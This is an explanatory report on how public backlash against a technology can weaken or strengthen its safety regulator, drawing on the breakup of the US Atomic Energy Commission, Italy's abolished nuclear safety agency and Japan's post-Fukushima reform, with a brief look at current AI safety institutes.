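# How backlash against a technology can dismantle or strengthen its safety regulator

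## What a safety regulator does and what a backlash can do to it

A safety regulator is a public body that sets or enforces safety rules for a technology. Most industrial countries have separate regulators for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and cars. Other public bodies test, monitor or advise on a technology but don't make or enforce rules. Most of the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023 are of this kind. The term "safety institution" covers both kinds.

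Public anger at a technology often leads to stricter oversight, as most people expect, because politicians want to show that they are acting and new powers for the regulator are an obvious thing to offer. But some safety bodies have been abolished or weakened after the same kind of anger. Italy's government abolished the country's nuclear safety agency in December 2011, six months after voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum, even though Italy still had old reactors to dismantle and waste to store. Hostility to a dangerous technology can leave fewer people checking that it is safe, partly because a backlash can tighten what the rules forbid while reducing what the people applying them are able to do.

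### The daily work

The safety regulator's job is most fully worked out in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes international nuclear safety standards, lists six functions for a national regulator: writing regulations and guides, authorising facilities, reviewing and assessing them, inspecting them, enforcing the rules, and informing and consulting the public. A company that wants to run a reactor must first submit a demonstration that the reactor is safe. The regulator assesses that demonstration before granting a licence and repeats the assessment over the life of the plant. Its inspectors make both announced and unannounced visits. If they find a risk, including one that nobody foresaw at licensing, the regulator must make the operator correct it.

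In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this work. According to the NRC's *How We Regulate*, its staff also review accidents and other reportable events every day and look for long-term trends, so that a fault at one plant can serve as a warning to the others. They run their own experiments and technical studies and follow up reports of wrongdoing.

About 150 resident inspectors, at least two per plant, form the core of reactor inspection, according to a 2022 NRC background note. On an ordinary day they read the operators' logbook in the control room, watch tests and repairs of important systems, ask employees whether anything worries them, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. They usually live near the plant, so they risk becoming friends with the people they inspect. To reduce that risk, the NRC requires them to disclose existing relationships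 with plant staff, discourages them from socializing with plant employees, and limits them to seven years at any one plant.

Testing works differently for mass-produced products. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside them into walls. Its researchers then analyse the results, share them with the public and prescribe national standards, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

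A body separate from the regulator can investigate incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Recipients do not have to carry out its recommendations, but they must respond formally, saying what they will or will not do and why. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, keeps a public database of this correspondence dating back to 1963.

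A regulator can refuse a licence or order a repair. An advisory body has to persuade someone else to do so, and its influence depends on the quality of its work, publicity and any duty others have to reply to its advice. A body that only tests products may have even less influence, because it needs the maker's consent unless it has a legal right to examine them. The same setback can therefore affect these bodies differently. A nuclear regulator that had to stop publishing could still shut down a reactor, but an advisory board that had to stop would lose most of its means of influence.

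### Backlash and populism

Journalists use "backlash" loosely, and political scientists have only recently tried to define it precisely. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Karen Alter and Michael Zürn (2020) say a backlash must aim to return to an earlier social condition, have goals and tactics that break with accepted political practice, and be prominent enough to have entered mainstream public debate. Backlashes often also involve accelerants such as nostalgia, emotional appeals, taboo-breaking and attempts to reshape institutions, which make the results harder to predict and can make them last. In their account, a backlash may fade, create a new political division, or return society to the earlier condition.

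Johanna Speyer objects that this definition hardly separates backlash from kinds of resistance scholars already had names for, above all norm contestation, or open dispute over a norm. In their closing article, *Theorising backlash politics* (2020), Alter and Zürn maintain that backlash is distinct and that treating it as ordinary protest with a regressive aim is a mistake.

Alter and Zürn require a backlash to seek a return to the past, as a campaign to close existing reactors does. That requirement would exclude a campaign to stop a machine that nobody has built yet, which would be odd, since the only difference is that it seeks to keep the present. Backlash here therefore means organised hostility to a technology, or to those who make or oversee it, that is strong enough to enter mainstream politics. This definition keeps Alter and Zürn's threshold because ministers and legislators control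 a regulator's budget and legal powers, and they seldom change either over a dispute that has not reached them.

Populism differs from backlash, though the two often occur together. In *Populism in Europe*, Cas Mudde defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. Mudde calls it "thin-centred", meaning that its core is small, so it combines easily with fuller ideologies such as socialism, nationalism or environmentalism.

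Populists may count scientists and regulators among the elite, but they don't have to. Canada's Social Credit movement, a successful populist movement, wanted the people to set the broad direction of policy and experts to work out how to achieve it. An expert body is probably most vulnerable when its findings contradict what a populist leader says the people want. A regulator is also vulnerable because much of its work is deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that kind of compromise looks like betrayal to someone who sees politics as a struggle between the pure and the corrupt.

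Backlash against a technology and populism can each occur without the other. Engineers and town councils can organise against a dam on its merits without talking about a corrupt elite, and a populist government can gut an agency that most voters have never heard of.

### Where the anger lands

Anger over a technology has at least four possible targets: the technology itself, the firms that sell it, the experts and regulators who vouched for it, and government in general. The effect on the regulator depends a good deal on the target.

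Suppose a fire on a new hydrogen train kills thirty passengers. Some people will want hydrogen trains banned. If they win, the rail regulator gets a simple rule to apply, and before long a minister may ask why it still needs its hydrogen specialists. Others will blame the manufacturer and want somebody to police it, which makes them natural allies of the regulator. The victims' families may turn on the inspectors who certified the train, especially if some of them used to work for the manufacturer, and demand a new body to replace the regulator. Whether the new body is better depends on who designs and staffs it. A party that has tried for years to shrink the transport ministry may use the fire to cut the ministry's inspectors along with its other staff.

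That party's motive has little to do with trains. Presidents of the United States have weakened agencies without pressure from a popular movement against a particular technology. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) gives Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan as examples, with methods that ranged from impoundment (withholding money that Congress has voted) to deliberate understaffing. When a safety body suffers during a backlash, finding out who made the decision and what they wanted beforehand therefore helps avoid blaming or crediting a movement for something its opponents or an uninterested government did.

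### Strict rules and weak inspectors

Restrictiveness and oversight capacity can move in opposite directions. Restrictiveness is how much of a technology the rules forbid. Oversight capacity is a body's ability to find and stop danger, which depends on its expertise, access to information, power to act, freedom to publish and independence.

Freeman and Jacobs make a closely related distinction between substantive deregulation, which weakens or repeals particular rules, and structural deregulation, which attacks an agency's ability to do its job. A president can do the latter by leaving the agency short of staff and without a permanent head, sidelining its experts, moving its resources elsewhere, giving it busywork or damaging its reputation. A repeal is fairly visible, opponents can usually challenge it in court, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. Structural damage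 is largely hard to see. US law requires agencies to give notice and take comments before they change most rules, but it exempts matters of agency management and personnel. Freeman and Jacobs conclude that existing law offers little protection and that only Congress can stop a president determined to weaken an agency this way.

Their article focuses on deregulators, who want both fewer rules and weaker agencies. A backlash against a technology can instead make the rules stricter while weakening the agency.

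A hypothetical country has six nuclear reactors, two more planned, and a regulator with a staff of sixty. After an accident abroad and months of protest, its parliament bans new reactors. The finance minister points out that the regulator will have nothing left to license, and the government dismisses fifty of the sixty staff. The six existing reactors keep running for another twenty years, and their spent fuel stays on site. Restrictiveness has increased because companies can no longer apply to build reactors, but oversight capacity has fallen because ten people cannot keep even two inspectors at each reactor.

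Let *p* be the expected number of serious accidents per reactor per year before the inspectors were dismissed, and *q* the number afterwards. Assume for simplicity that the two new reactors would have been as dangerous as the six old ones. Without the ban or the dismissals, the country would eventually have had 8*p* accidents a year. With both, it has 6*q*, which is worse if losing the inspectors makes each old reactor over a third more dangerous. But the new reactors would have taken perhaps ten years to build, and until then the country would have had only 6*p* accidents a year, so during that time any increase in risk at the old reactors makes it less safe. Banning new reactors and keeping the inspectors would have given 6*p* throughout, which is better than either.

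Germany has taken something close to that last course. After the Fukushima disaster, parliament voted in June 2011, by a broad cross-party majority, to phase out nuclear power, and the last three power plants shut down on 15 April 2023. Yet *Status report Nuclear Energy in the Federal Republic of Germany 2024* (Bredberg, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) still lists many nuclear facilities. Operators are dismantling the closed plants under nuclear licences. At the end of 2024, six research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel factory were running, and highly radioactive material was in interim storage awaiting a final repository. The Baden-Württemberg Ministry for the Environment, in *Regulatory oversight*, reports that it supervises the dismantling of five nuclear power plants in that state alone, as well as storage sites and a former reprocessing plant.

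In the United States, an owner has up to sixty years to finish decommissioning a closed reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*. Several plants finished in the 1990s but could not get rid of their spent fuel because the federal government had not built its planned repository. The fuel remains in licensed storage under NRC regulation. The finance minister's argument in the invented country fails because licensing new plants is only part of the regulator's job, and the rest continues for decades after the last reactor closes.

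### Four ways to dismantle a safety body

Dismissing fifty inspectors is one method among several. It helps to keep four apart, because they leave different traces and call for different repairs.

Abolition is the legal end of a body, whether or not a successor keeps its staff and tasks. For example, protests against field trials of engineered trees might lead a parliament to repeal the law that created its Gene Technology Board. If the Board's forty scientists move to a new agency with the same duties, the country may have lost only the Board's name. If three of them move to the agriculture ministry and the rest find other work, the country has lost the regulator in practice as well as in law. The repeal reads the same in both cases, so the statute book alone doesn't show whether the Board's work continues.

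Defunding a regulator means removing or withholding the money it needs, though its legal basis may remain. For example, a legislature might leave its drone safety agency all its powers, including the power to ground any aircraft, but cut its budget by 90%. The agency could still ground a dangerous drone, but it would no longer have the staff to find out which drones are dangerous.

Politicisation replaces professional judgement with political direction, through appointments, dismissals or control of what a body publishes. For example, a new minister might dismiss a pesticide office's chief toxicologist, appoint a campaign adviser to the post, and require the ministry's approval for each report. The office's budget and headcount would stay the same, so anyone who looked only at resources could easily miss the change. The adviser might have orders to clear every pesticide or to condemn every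 one, so politicisation can bias a regulator for or against a technology.

Bypass occurs when a safety body remains in place but others make decisions without considering its findings. For example, a city might license a fleet of driverless buses without reading a testing institute's report that their brakes fail in heavy rain. Banning the buses without reading a report that found them safe would also be bypass. Disagreement alone is not bypass. When the FAA declines an NTSB recommendation and publicly explains why, it has considered the finding, and the public can judge its reasons.

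The methods mix in practice. A government that wants to be rid of a body may first leave its top post empty, then cut its budget while nobody is there to defend it, and abolish it once it has visibly stopped being useful. Some methods also take more effort than others. Abolishing a statutory body requires a vote in the legislature, which opponents can see coming, whereas a body can be bypassed through inattention alone.

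### A yardstick for before and after

Comparing cases as different as reactors and vaccines requires asking the same questions about each regulator before and after the backlash. The five-part framework below was made for this report and is not an established scale. The last two columns apply it to the invented nuclear country, with some details filled in.

| Part of oversight capacity | What to look for | Before the ban | After the ban |
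|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff who can judge the technology for themselves | Sixty, including fuel and waste specialists | Ten, with no specialist in stored fuel |
| Access to information | Rights to enter sites, see records and test products, and the people to use them | Inspectors at every plant every day | One announced visit a year |
| Power to act | Licences, orders, fines | Can order a reactor to shut down | The same |
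| Freedom to publish | Whether findings come out without a minister's or a company's consent | Publishes every inspection report | The same, with far fewer reports |
| Independence | Protection of the head and staff from ministers and from the industry | Head has a fixed term | Minister can dismiss the head at will |

The yardstick has no weights and gives no total score. If a regulator loses expertise but gains power to act, the result is mixed, and any overall judgment depends on which change matters more for that technology. The invented case is easier to judge because nothing improved, though a lawyer comparing the regulator's formal powers before and after would have found no change.

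Inspection hours can also mislead, because they measure effort rather than what inspectors catch. The NRC has revised its inspection programme, and *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, puts the combined cut in direct inspection hours from this and earlier reforms at about 40 per cent. NEI argues that the remaining effort will go to the issues that matter most for safety, and that every operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. A trade association has its own reasons to welcome fewer inspections, but the argument could still be right. Problems that inspectors used to catch and now miss would be better evidence, but they tend to come to light late.

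### The AI bodies

The safety institutions for artificial intelligence are young, and of the three that matter most here, only one is a regulator. The American one is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It assesses new AI models with the cooperation of the companies that make them. In November 2026, at a time of growing public anxiety about AI, ABC News reported that the centre had $10 million a year in funding and no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. It also lacked a firm legal basis that summer, when a House committee had only just advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI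 security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget and is part of the government's science and technology department. It too tests models and does research but cannot forbid a company to release a model. Both bodies rely on a founding bargain in which companies cooperate and governments keep the rules light. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The Commission can demand information from the companies that provide these models and fine those that break the rules.

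## Abolition that led to a separate regulator: the US Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety. After years of attack by scientists, environmental groups and some state governments, Congress abolished it and divided its work between two new agencies, one of which, the NRC, took over safety regulation. The case is a good test of whether a public fight over a technology can leave its safety regulator stronger. The records are unusually full, though much of this section draws on work by historians employed by the NRC.

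### One agency with two duties

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC the added jobs of encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that one agency could not do all three jobs without conflict. The AEC's staff wrote careful safety rules, but its five commissioners worried more about whether anyone would build reactors. One of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that the new industry might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

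The conflict became public a year later. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to be confident the reactor could run safely there. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the report. In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin anyway, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before it started the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, said the commissioners would not ordinarily do this, but that waiting "might delay a very important program".

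The AEC could act like this partly because it answered to a single, friendly committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that both chambers sent the committee every bill on atomic energy and usually accepted its recommendations. A senator who disliked what the AEC was doing therefore had no other committee to take a complaint or a bill to.

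The Detroit decision angered the committee's members, and in 1957 they pushed through a law that made the expert panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. Their staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. But the committee also wanted reactors built quickly, often faster than the AEC did, and its pressure gave the commissioners another reason to put growth first.

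### The case against the AEC

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by about 50 per cent, so each employee had more than four times as much work. The new plants were also several times larger than any that had operated before.

Opposition grew at the same time. A long controversy over fallout from weapons tests had already made people nervous about radiation, and local protests in the early 1960s had helped stop two proposed plants. In the late 1960s environmentalists complained that nuclear plants were discharging hot water into rivers and killing fish. The AEC replied that it had no legal authority over anything but radiation, and the courts agreed. Some members of Congress then proposed bills to give it that authority, but the AEC opposed them unless coal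 and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive, which a body concerned only with safety would have had little reason to consider.

The scientific case against the AEC was weaker in the dispute over radiation standards. The AEC's annual limit was 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect) for a person standing at a plant's boundary all year, and an average of 0.17 rem for large populations. Most plants released far less than the rules allowed, typically under 3 per cent of the permitted amount in liquids and under 1 per cent in gases in 1968. In autumn 1969, however, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin calculated that if everyone in the country received the permissible population dose, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, which they later raised to 32,000. Both worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory,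 which the AEC funded, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders.

The AEC answered that its critics had extrapolated from the effects of high doses, and that the whole nation could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. Walker and Wellock report that most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC. But a limit a hundred times higher than plants needed was hard to defend, and Minnesota had already told one plant to keep to about 3 per cent of it. In June 1971 the AEC proposed to cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limit. The AEC probably had the stronger scientific argument, but it lost because too few people trusted it.

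A month later, the AEC lost a court case over its environmental rules. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC proposed to rely on other agencies' assessments, and to have its licensing boards consider the environment only if someone raised it at a hearing. Environmentalists challenged these rules over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay, and on 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in their favour. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the judges wrote that the AEC could not sit back "like an umpire" and had to look into environmental questions itself at every stage. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, an article on the ruling, this meant the AEC had to reconsider permits it had issued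 before 4 March 1971.

The AEC's staff adopted their narrow reading because they were overwhelmed with applications and expected long delays. But the agency already had a legal duty to examine these hazards, and it had arranged its procedures so that it would seldom need to.

The ruling changed the AEC from within. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman for ten years, resigned that July, and President Nixon replaced him with James Schlesinger, an economist, who decided not to appeal. In October Schlesinger told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that environmental issues were also giving other congressional committees a claim on nuclear matters, and the Joint Committee lost the monopoly that had protected the agency.

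### The emergency-cooling hearings

The most serious technical charge concerned reactors that lose their cooling water. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and will melt unless cooled, so reactors have emergency systems that pump in more water. The AEC's experts had long assumed that even if these systems failed, the containment building would hold the radioactivity. In 1966 the advisory committee warned that the core of a large reactor might melt through the building's floor, and a task force confirmed the next year that the building could fail. Safety now depended mainly on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at anything near full scale. The AEC took money from the reactor meant to test it and spent it on developing breeder reactors, over the objections of its own regulatory staff.

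In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's site in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to predict that emergency cooling systems would work. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed in other ways.

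The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It had done much the same in the mid-1960s, when it did not publish a revised study of reactor accidents by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1957 the scientists had estimated that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and when they revised the estimate for larger reactors, they found worse consequences.

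News of the Idaho tests got out. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier to protest the misuse of technology, called them vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, which took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. AEC experts disagreed with one another in public, and opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who rejected its position. The final rule made a few small but important changes to the interim one.

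These hearings gave the critics their best evidence about technical oversight. Some of the AEC's own staff had seen the problem early, but officials who wanted to develop new reactors controlled the research money, and the agency had strong reasons to keep bad news quiet. A separate failure in Kansas also supported the critics' case. In 1970, before it had studied the geology thoroughly, the AEC announced that it would store radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine there. The state geologist's objections proved correct, and the plan collapsed in 1972.

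Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate best known for attacking unsafe cars, brought publicity to the issue, but only after other people had done most of the damage to the AEC's reputation. In 1973 Nader and the group Friends of the Earth sued to shut down 20 reactors because of the doubts about emergency cooling, and lost. Nader's national gathering of antinuclear groups, Critical Mass, met in November 1974, a month after President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) lists a leader of the Union of Concerned Scientists and the environmentalists' lawyer from the Calvert Cliffs case among the witnesses who testified, but not Nader.

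### Protest or the energy crisis?

Congress might have broken up the AEC for reasons that had little to do with the backlash. Nixon had wanted to reorganise the government's energy programmes since 1971. His first plan would have moved the policy and funding of the AEC's research to a new Department of Natural Resources but otherwise left the agency alone. In June 1973 he proposed splitting the AEC's work between a new administration for research and development and a separate commission for licensing. Arab producers imposed an oil embargo that autumn. In November Nixon asked Congress on television to act on the two energy bodies before his other reforms, because the country needed to become self-sufficient in energy. He also hoped that a separate regulator would license plants faster.

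The Senate Committee on Government Operations listed its reasons in a similar order. It first said it wanted to consolidate scattered energy research and regulate nuclear power better, then called separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose" that answered growing criticism. The energy crisis therefore seems to explain why Congress acted in 1974 and why it wanted a large research agency.

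It explains much less about the regulator. A government interested only in pooling research could have moved the whole AEC, inspectors included, into the new energy administration. For safety, the White House bill would have done little more than rename the AEC and leave its regulatory division unchanged. The critics' influence is easiest to see in how the senators rewrote that half of the bill. After hearing from environmental groups and recalling AEC officials to answer them, they gave the new commission its own research office and required companies to report dangerous defects and the Senate to confirm every commissioner.

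By then, critics and supporters of nuclear power both wanted to divide the AEC's two duties, as NRC's *Our History* records. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while supporters wanted quicker licences and a regulator whose approval the public would believe. In 1971 some critics had demanded an end to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then running, which would have cost the industry more than the split. Congress instead strengthened oversight without forbidding anything. The public mood probably helped, since polls did not find more opponents than supporters of new plants until 1979.

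President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. About 6,300 AEC employees went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the national laboratories, uranium enrichment, reactor development and nuclear weapons production. It also absorbed the Interior Department's coal research and some solar and geothermal work. Nearly 2,000 went to the NRC, which became responsible for licensing, inspection, rule-making, protecting nuclear material against theft, and its own safety research. Both bodies opened on 19 January 1975. Congress abolished the Joint Committee two years later.

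### The yardstick applied

| Part of oversight capacity | AEC, about 1971 | NRC, 1975 to 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Able staff with far too many applications | Mostly the same staff, in greater numbers, with safety researchers added |
| Access to information | Development officials ran the safety research | Own research office; companies had to report defects; nobody systematically compared faults across plants |
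| Power to act | Could refuse or attach conditions to licences, but the commissioners also wanted plants built | Same basic powers, with some new ones over government reactors and waste stores |
| Freedom to publish | Held back an accident study and the cooling tests | Published a major accident study and later retreated from part of it |
| Independence | Commissioners responsible for both growth and safety | Commissioners responsible for safety alone; some promotional attitudes remained |

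Independence improved most, because the NRC's commissioners made the final decisions on safety and had no reactor programme of their own to defend. The president still appointed them, however.

The gain in resources was smaller than it first appears. The AEC's regulatory division had 1,400 staff and an operating budget of $54.4 million in fiscal year 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected the new commission to have 1,923 staff and $125.4 million the following year. But the government had already requested 1,745 regulatory staff for that year without counting the reorganisation, so the split itself added fewer than 200 people. Some $53 million of the new budget was for safety research, which the AEC's development side had previously managed. Regulation's share of the AEC's spending on civilian reactors had already grown from 3.8 per cent in 1969 to 14 per cent in 1974.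 Pressure from critics and a growing industry had begun to strengthen the regulators before Congress abolished the agency, so some of the improvement might have come without abolition.

### A candle and a stuck valve

The NRC (2014) has since credited the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but its early record was poorer than that suggests. The NRC kept the AEC's staff, which preserved knowledge that would have taken years to rebuild, but the staff also kept their old habits and assumptions.

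The NRC was two months old when a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a lighted candle to look for air leaks, set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled both the main safety systems of one reactor and the backups that engineers had relied on to take over if those failed. Because the agency was so new, the fire is better evidence about the rules it had inherited than about its own work. The fire prompted the commission to write new rules on fire protection.

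Three Mile Island is harder to excuse. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The control-room instruments did not clearly show the operators what was happening. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators mistakenly reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped. Careful studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and for several days NRC officials gave alarming and contradictory accounts of whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

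The accident began with a minor fault that people made worse, not with the sudden break of a large pipe, which the AEC and its critics had argued about for years. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. According to Wellock, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the AEC commissioned in 1972 and the NRC issued in 1975, had identified important weaknesses behind the accident. The study had also presented the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires, floods and plane crashes, and after heavy criticism the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that summary in January 1979. The AEC would probably have been less open about such an embarrassment, but the NRC still had the study for more than three years without acting on its most important parts.

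President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. In October 1979 it reported that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that the agency focused too much on licensing new plants, paid too little attention to how existing ones ran, and retained traces of the AEC's promotional outlook. These findings are strong evidence that a new name and a narrower legal duty had not been enough. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more authority.

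After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980, toughened the training and testing of operators, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. It also set up an office to study operating experience across all plants, work whose absence had done so much harm. It is impossible to know whether the AEC would have done as much after a similar accident, but its handling of the Idaho tests suggests that it would at least have been slower to admit the problem.

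### Survival, and a comparison with Japan

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) ends its history of the break-up in the early 1980s, when the AEC's two successors, the Department of Energy and the NRC, survived efforts to dismantle them. The department was new, and had absorbed the AEC's former research arm in 1977. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on a promise to abolish it, and in 1982 he asked Congress to move most of its work elsewhere, but Congress did not agree. Reagan wanted a smaller federal government and was friendly to nuclear power, so the antinuclear movement can hardly be blamed for that attempt. The NRC remains a separate regulator, although the mission statement it adopted in 2025 includes "enabling" the use of nuclear technology.

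Japan made a similar change after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Parliament abolished the agency in 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. Most of the first staff came from the old agency, as they had at the NRC, but the new law restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. Only two reactors were running when the authority opened that September, and the government had just announced that it aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s. But the utilities still hoped to restart dozens of reactors, and from July 2013 they had to meet the authority's new safety standards first.

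The US and Japanese cases both fit the idea that a successor regulator appears because the technology keeps running, although most of Japan's reactors had stopped. In both countries, the industry needed licences and the public no longer believed the body issuing them, so the companies stood to benefit from a credible regulator. In 1974 American officials were projecting growth from 43 reactors to about 1,000 by the end of the century, and nobody could seriously propose leaving them without a regulator.

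A more practical explanation fits just as well. The AEC's regulatory division and the Japanese agency already had their own staff and routines, so legislators could move most of the people to a new body instead of building one from scratch. We can't tell from either case which reason mattered more. A country that gives up nuclear power altogether is a harder test, because its old plants and waste still need inspectors but no company is waiting for permission to open a reactor.

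## Abolition without a ready successor: Italy's nuclear safety agency and the US Office of Technology Assessment

Italy has given up nuclear power twice. In November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against it in a referendum, and the government permanently closed the three remaining plants, a fourth having shut in 1978. The inspectors of the plants and their waste stayed in public service but moved from one parent body to another. From 2008 they formed a department of ISPRA, the state's environmental research institute.

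### An agency for new reactors

In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government decided to build reactors again. *Law No. 99 of 23 July 2009* (2009), a long act mostly about helping Italian firms grow and export, required rules for siting the new plants and created a Nuclear Safety Agency to regulate them. On paper the agency was strong. Ministries could not license a nuclear activity against its advice. Its inspectors could enter any nuclear facility, and it could fine an operator up to €150 million or suspend its work. Parliamentary committees could block the appointment of any of its five members, who would serve for seven years and could not work for the industry for a year afterwards.

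But the law provided no new money. The agency was to take up to 50 employees from ISPRA's nuclear department and up to 50 from ENEA, the state energy research body, which was then helping to prepare the nuclear revival. The law also called for a campaign to inform Italians about nuclear energy, "with particular reference to its safety and low cost". Opponents of the reactors could easily have seen the agency as part of the effort to promote nuclear power.

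Filling the five seats took eighteen months. According to ISPRA's *Completed the Management of the National Nuclear Safety Agency*, the last member won approval on 26 January 2011, six weeks before the tsunami struck Fukushima. The chairman was Umberto Veronesi, a famous cancer specialist who had publicly supported nuclear power.

By then the agency had a board but had not taken over the inspectors' work. OECD/NEA (2011), in a profile of Italy's radioactive waste programme, still named ISPRA as the body that inspected nuclear sites. The delay had already set back the timetable for choosing a national waste repository, because the government wanted the agency to help set the selection criteria.

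### The referendum and the austerity decree

In a referendum on 12 and 13 June 2011, about 94 per cent of voters rejected a return to nuclear power, on a turnout of about 55 per cent. The government had already halted its nuclear programme that spring, partly in the hope of avoiding the vote. The referendum concerned nuclear energy production. It did not repeal the article that had created the agency, and it did not address whether to reduce oversight of the old plants.

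A new government closed the agency as part of a package to deal with Italy's public debt. Berlusconi resigned in November 2011 as the cost of that debt soared, and Mario Monti, an economist, replaced him. On 6 December Monti's cabinet issued decree-law 201, which contained tax rises, pension cuts and savings. One article merged two large pension funds into a third and closed several smaller bodies, including the nuclear agency and two other regulators that Italy had only just created, for water and for the post.

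The same decree also closed the postal regulator, although Italians had held no referendum on the postal service. The search for savings was therefore enough to close a new body with few staff and few supporters. Existing authorities took over the regulation of water and post. The final version of the decree gave the nuclear agency's duties to ISPRA for the time being.

Austerity explains less of the closure than it seems to, because the agency was never meant to cost extra and the money saved was trivial. *Decreto legislativo 4 marzo 2014, n. 45*, the later decree that set up a permanent replacement, records that the ministry passed €1,205,000 of the agency's start-up money to ISPRA. If the government had still been planning reactors, it would have needed somebody to license them and would probably have kept the agency. The antinuclear movement's victory in the referendum took away the main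 reason politicians had for keeping it, and the debt crisis then gave ministers an occasion to close it. Blaming the movement alone would be unfair, since its campaign was against new reactors.

### Temporary arrangements

Abolishing the agency did not stop inspections, because the inspectors had never left ISPRA, but Italy lost the separate and probably larger regulator it had been about to get. It still had to regulate about 28,000 cubic metres of radioactive waste at 21 nuclear sites, according to the OECD/NEA. A former spent-fuel reprocessing plant at Saluggia, in the north-west, held about 220 cubic metres of this waste as liquid, which still had to be converted into a more stable form.

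In January 2012, weeks after the abolition, the government asked the IAEA to review Italy's system of nuclear regulation. A team of fourteen regulators from ten countries arrived almost five years later. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Italy* (2016) shows that ISPRA had ample legal powers but too few people to use them. Its inspectors could enter any site, demand any document and seize installations, and the team judged that ISPRA made its safety decisions independently. But it had only 35 technical staff for nuclear and radiation safety, about 40 per cent of whom would retire within five to seven years. Its budget for this work was about €3.5 million a year, including salaries.

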